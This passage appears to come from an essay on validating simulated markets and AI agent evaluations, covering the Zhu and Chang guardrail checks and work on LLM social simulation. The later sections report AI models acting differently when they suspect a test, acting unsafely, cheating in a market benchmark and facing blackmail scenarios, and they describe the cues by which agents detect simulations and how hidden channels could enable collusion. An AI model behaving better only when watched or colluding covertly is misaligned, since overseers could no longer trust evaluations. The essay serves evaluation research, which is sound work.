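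This comparison used only 18 conversations, so it doesn't prove that pressure lowers profit, but it does mean the researchers couldn't assume a model was pursuing profit just because it was told to. Similarly, GPT-5.5 didn't cheat more in BazaarBench when told to, so its results there can't show how well the market would withstand a determined cheater.

Zhu and Chang then replaced the language model with two scripted sellers, whose behavior they knew exactly, and tested them with 60 buyers. One always made the most profitable offer. The other forced buyers to take extras that cost more than they were worth, unless the guardrails prevented it. These are the effects of adding both guardrails:

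| Scripted seller | Buyers' gain | Seller's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the most profitable offer | +44.0 | −68.5 | −24.5 |
| Forces wasteful extras on buyers | +44.0 | −25.3 | +18.7 |

Without guardrails, the profit-maximizing seller took everything the buyers could have gained, but also sold each one the most valuable combination of features. The guardrails could therefore only redistribute the gains or reduce them. They increased total welfare only when the seller wasted some of the possible gains. Buyers gained the same amount whether or not the seller was wasteful, so a study that reported only buyers' gains would have missed the difference.

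### Four checks before a policy claim

Zhu and Chang propose that a study of a simulated market should pass four checks before anyone uses it to support a policy:

1. Incentives: agents respond measurably to the goals they are said to have. A seller under more pressure to make a profit should seek more profit.
2. Protocol: only the rule being tested differs between the groups. They share the same message format, decision rules, number of rounds and software for reading offers.
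3. Stability: the effect is larger than the variation between repeated conversations. Three conversations with one buyer still count as one buyer.
4. Accounting: the study reports completed deals, buyers' gain, sellers' profit and welfare together.

The claim is invalid if either of the first two is known to have failed. If the evidence is too weak, the result is inconclusive, which is not the same as finding no effect. The original hotel result was invalid because of the offer format. The corrected experiment was inconclusive on incentives and stability, so Zhu and Chang don't claim that guardrails work or that they fail.

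The hotel market also gave the guardrails little opportunity to help. For 43 of the 60 buyers, the outside option had a negative value, so almost any deal was better than none. Sellers had only two rounds of questions to learn about a buyer, so the first guardrail had little to block. All the language models came from one family, and none was large.

Most studies of simulated markets could adopt these checks with modest extra effort. I expect the second to catch many mistakes, because scaffolds often change along with the rule under study. Zhu and Chang describe the four checks as a minimum, and a study can pass them all without comparing its market to a real one.

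### Believable agents and valid simulations

Social scientists have faced the problem of comparing simulations with reality for decades. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate people interacting. Twenty-two relied mainly on subjective checks, such as asking people whether the agents seemed believable, and 15 of those used only such checks. Some studies had a language model judge the simulation. About half included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg call progress. One person classified all the studies. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so the proportions may have changed.

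By their standard, a simulation is valid if it is accurate enough for its stated purpose. This requires evidence about the mechanism or outcome the simulation is supposed to explain, comparison with data from people, and results from several runs. Many objective checks fail the first requirement. For example, showing that agents write like real users does little to validate a study of how an algorithm affects what people share. The researchers would need to show that agents share posts as people do.

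A simulation can also match a real outcome for the wrong reasons. A model may reproduce a well-known social pattern because its training data described it, and different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes an older remedy for the second problem, which is to require a simulation to match several real patterns at once, at different scales. For example, fewer wrong explanations would remain possible if a simulated market had to match typical prices, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, and how prices react to a shortage.

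Larooij and Törnberg suspect that language models make validation harder, because the same input can produce different outputs and nobody can fully explain why a model gives a particular answer. In their April 2025 preprint, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, they said even the most rigorous validation they found was inadequate. In the published version, they say such studies rarely succeed.

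### The case for simulating people

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers the best reply, though it appeared at about the same time and wasn't written as an answer. In one study it cites, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects across a set of experiments, after an adjustment for measurement error. In another, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to a model, which predicted the person's survey answers 85% as accurately as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the model would get 68% right.

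Anthis and colleagues acknowledge five problems with using language models to simulate people: too little diversity, bias, a tendency to please, reasoning unlike a person's, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. They think researchers can make progress on all five, for example by using long interviews instead of a few demographic labels. For now they recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

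The first problem could easily mislead someone testing a trading agent. In one game that Anthis and colleagues describe, two players each choose a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points. A player who chooses one less than the other gets 20 extra points. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's median choice was 17. An agent tuned to beat simulated opponents that choose 20 would pick 19 and earn 39 points. Against a person who chooses 17, it would earn only 19 points, while choosing 16 would have earned 36.

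The reply convinces me that simulated people are useful for exploring ideas, but the two main accuracy results concern individual answers and average effects in experiments, not markets. Errors that agents share don't cancel out in a market. If 1,000 simulated buyers each misjudge what they would pay by about $1, independently and with no bias toward high or low, their average is off by only about 3 cents, but if they all overestimate by $1, the average is off by $1. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that researchers often treat evidence about individual agents as if it validated the whole simulation.

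Some simulation builders have become more careful. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) says that simulations can help researchers refine hypotheses but aren't direct evidence about the people or organizations they represent. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) supplements established methods for validating simulations with checks of its language agents' coherence.

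### What changes when the real agents are machines

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed simulations of people. A test of AI agents has an advantage over these simulations because it can use the same models, scaffolds and instructions that companies will deploy, so nobody has to show that the agents resemble the real ones. But the customers, goods and platform rules are usually still simulated, and they can determine the result. In BazaarBench, for example, most of the profit from cheating disappeared when the assumption about inspections changed.

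Testers can check a simulation's parts one at a time, but a part that is realistic in one setting may not be in another. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) compared agents with real users of the social network X and found a closer match in English than in German. It recommends running simulations only in the setting where researchers have validated their parts.

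Regulators often want to know the effects of a rule that no market has tried, so there is no real outcome to compare with the simulation. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that ordinary tests of predictive accuracy don't solve this problem and calls for explicit conditions on when simulations may inform important decisions.

Researchers could partly test a simulated economy by using it to forecast the effects of a planned change. Suppose a marketplace plans to raise its fee from 5% to 8%. Researchers could publish the simulation's forecast of prices and completed deals before the increase, then compare it with the results. They should also compare it with a simple forecast, such as prices and deals staying the same. The model couldn't have memorized the results, because they wouldn't exist yet. A few successes would make the simulation more credible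 for similar fee changes, but not for a new privacy rule.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may act differently if it suspects it is being tested. It might behave better because it thinks an evaluator is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody will be hurt. In either case, the test doesn't measure what the agent would do if it believed the situation was real.

*SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, checked the models' written reasoning about hazardous tasks for suspicion that they were being tested. This suspicion appeared in 19% of episodes where the model responded once and 6% of those where it controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't.

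If suspicion explains the difference between these rates and the model suspects a test half the time, the tester would measure an unsafe rate of 31.5%. The rate in deployment would be 39% if nothing there made the model suspicious. But suspicion may not be the cause, because more obvious dangers might both look like tests and make a model more cautious. *SayDo* finds no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes overall. In one episode, the model wrote that refusing might be the correct answer in the test, then poured the liquid anyway.

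Models' suspicion that they are being tested has already made some results unusable. Anthropic withheld full results from tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail and other crimes, according to the system card quoted in Willison (2025). The model had often said that it recognized the tests, so Anthropic didn't trust its behavior in them to represent what it would do in a real situation.

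A model's written reasoning can also leave out most of its suspicion that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that researchers examined the model's internal activity as well as its text. They found internal signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. Clear signs appeared only internally in 6.5% of turns, and both internally and in the text in 0.3%. The text therefore revealed fewer than one in twenty of the clear internal cases. In another 9.4% of turns, the internal evidence was ambiguous.

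Researchers can also change a model's internal activity to test whether recognizing a test affects its behavior. The forum post *igor ivanov s shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card on one such experiment. One change made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misaligned behavior, while random changes had much smaller effects. This is better evidence than comparing runs in which the model did and didn't suspect a test, although the change might also have affected something else.

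### Making a simulation harder to recognize

Simulated worlds contain extra clues that they aren't real. *Trilemma* (2026) distinguishes agents that notice a simulation from agents that think someone built the situation to test them. Those that noticed only the simulation mostly did so because the clock moved forward with each tool call. A trading agent could notice that a parcel arrives after three messages, however long it spends writing them.

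Testers can remove some of the clues that an environment is simulated. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looked after a crew in a simulated habitat. One agent guessed that the habitat was simulated because the equipment readings were all zero at the start. The researchers then fixed other defects and ran the equipment for 24 simulated hours before the agents took over. In 672 later episodes, no agent wrote in its report that it was in a simulation, though the researchers note that this doesn't guarantee the agents believed the habitat was real.

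Removing clues that a market is a test may be harder than in other evaluations, because one suspicious trader can tell the others. A tester can search the traders' messages for such warnings and report results with and without the affected markets. Small real markets such as Project Deal avoid part of the problem because they involve real people and goods, but they can't safely include fraud on the scale that BazaarBench tested.

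Testers also have to check that a simulation's assumed boundaries hold, for example that agents meant to be isolated cannot communicate. Suppose a test for price fixing compares markets where sellers can message each other with markets where they can't. If sellers in the second group have a hidden channel, prices could be equally high in both, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the sellers had no agreement.
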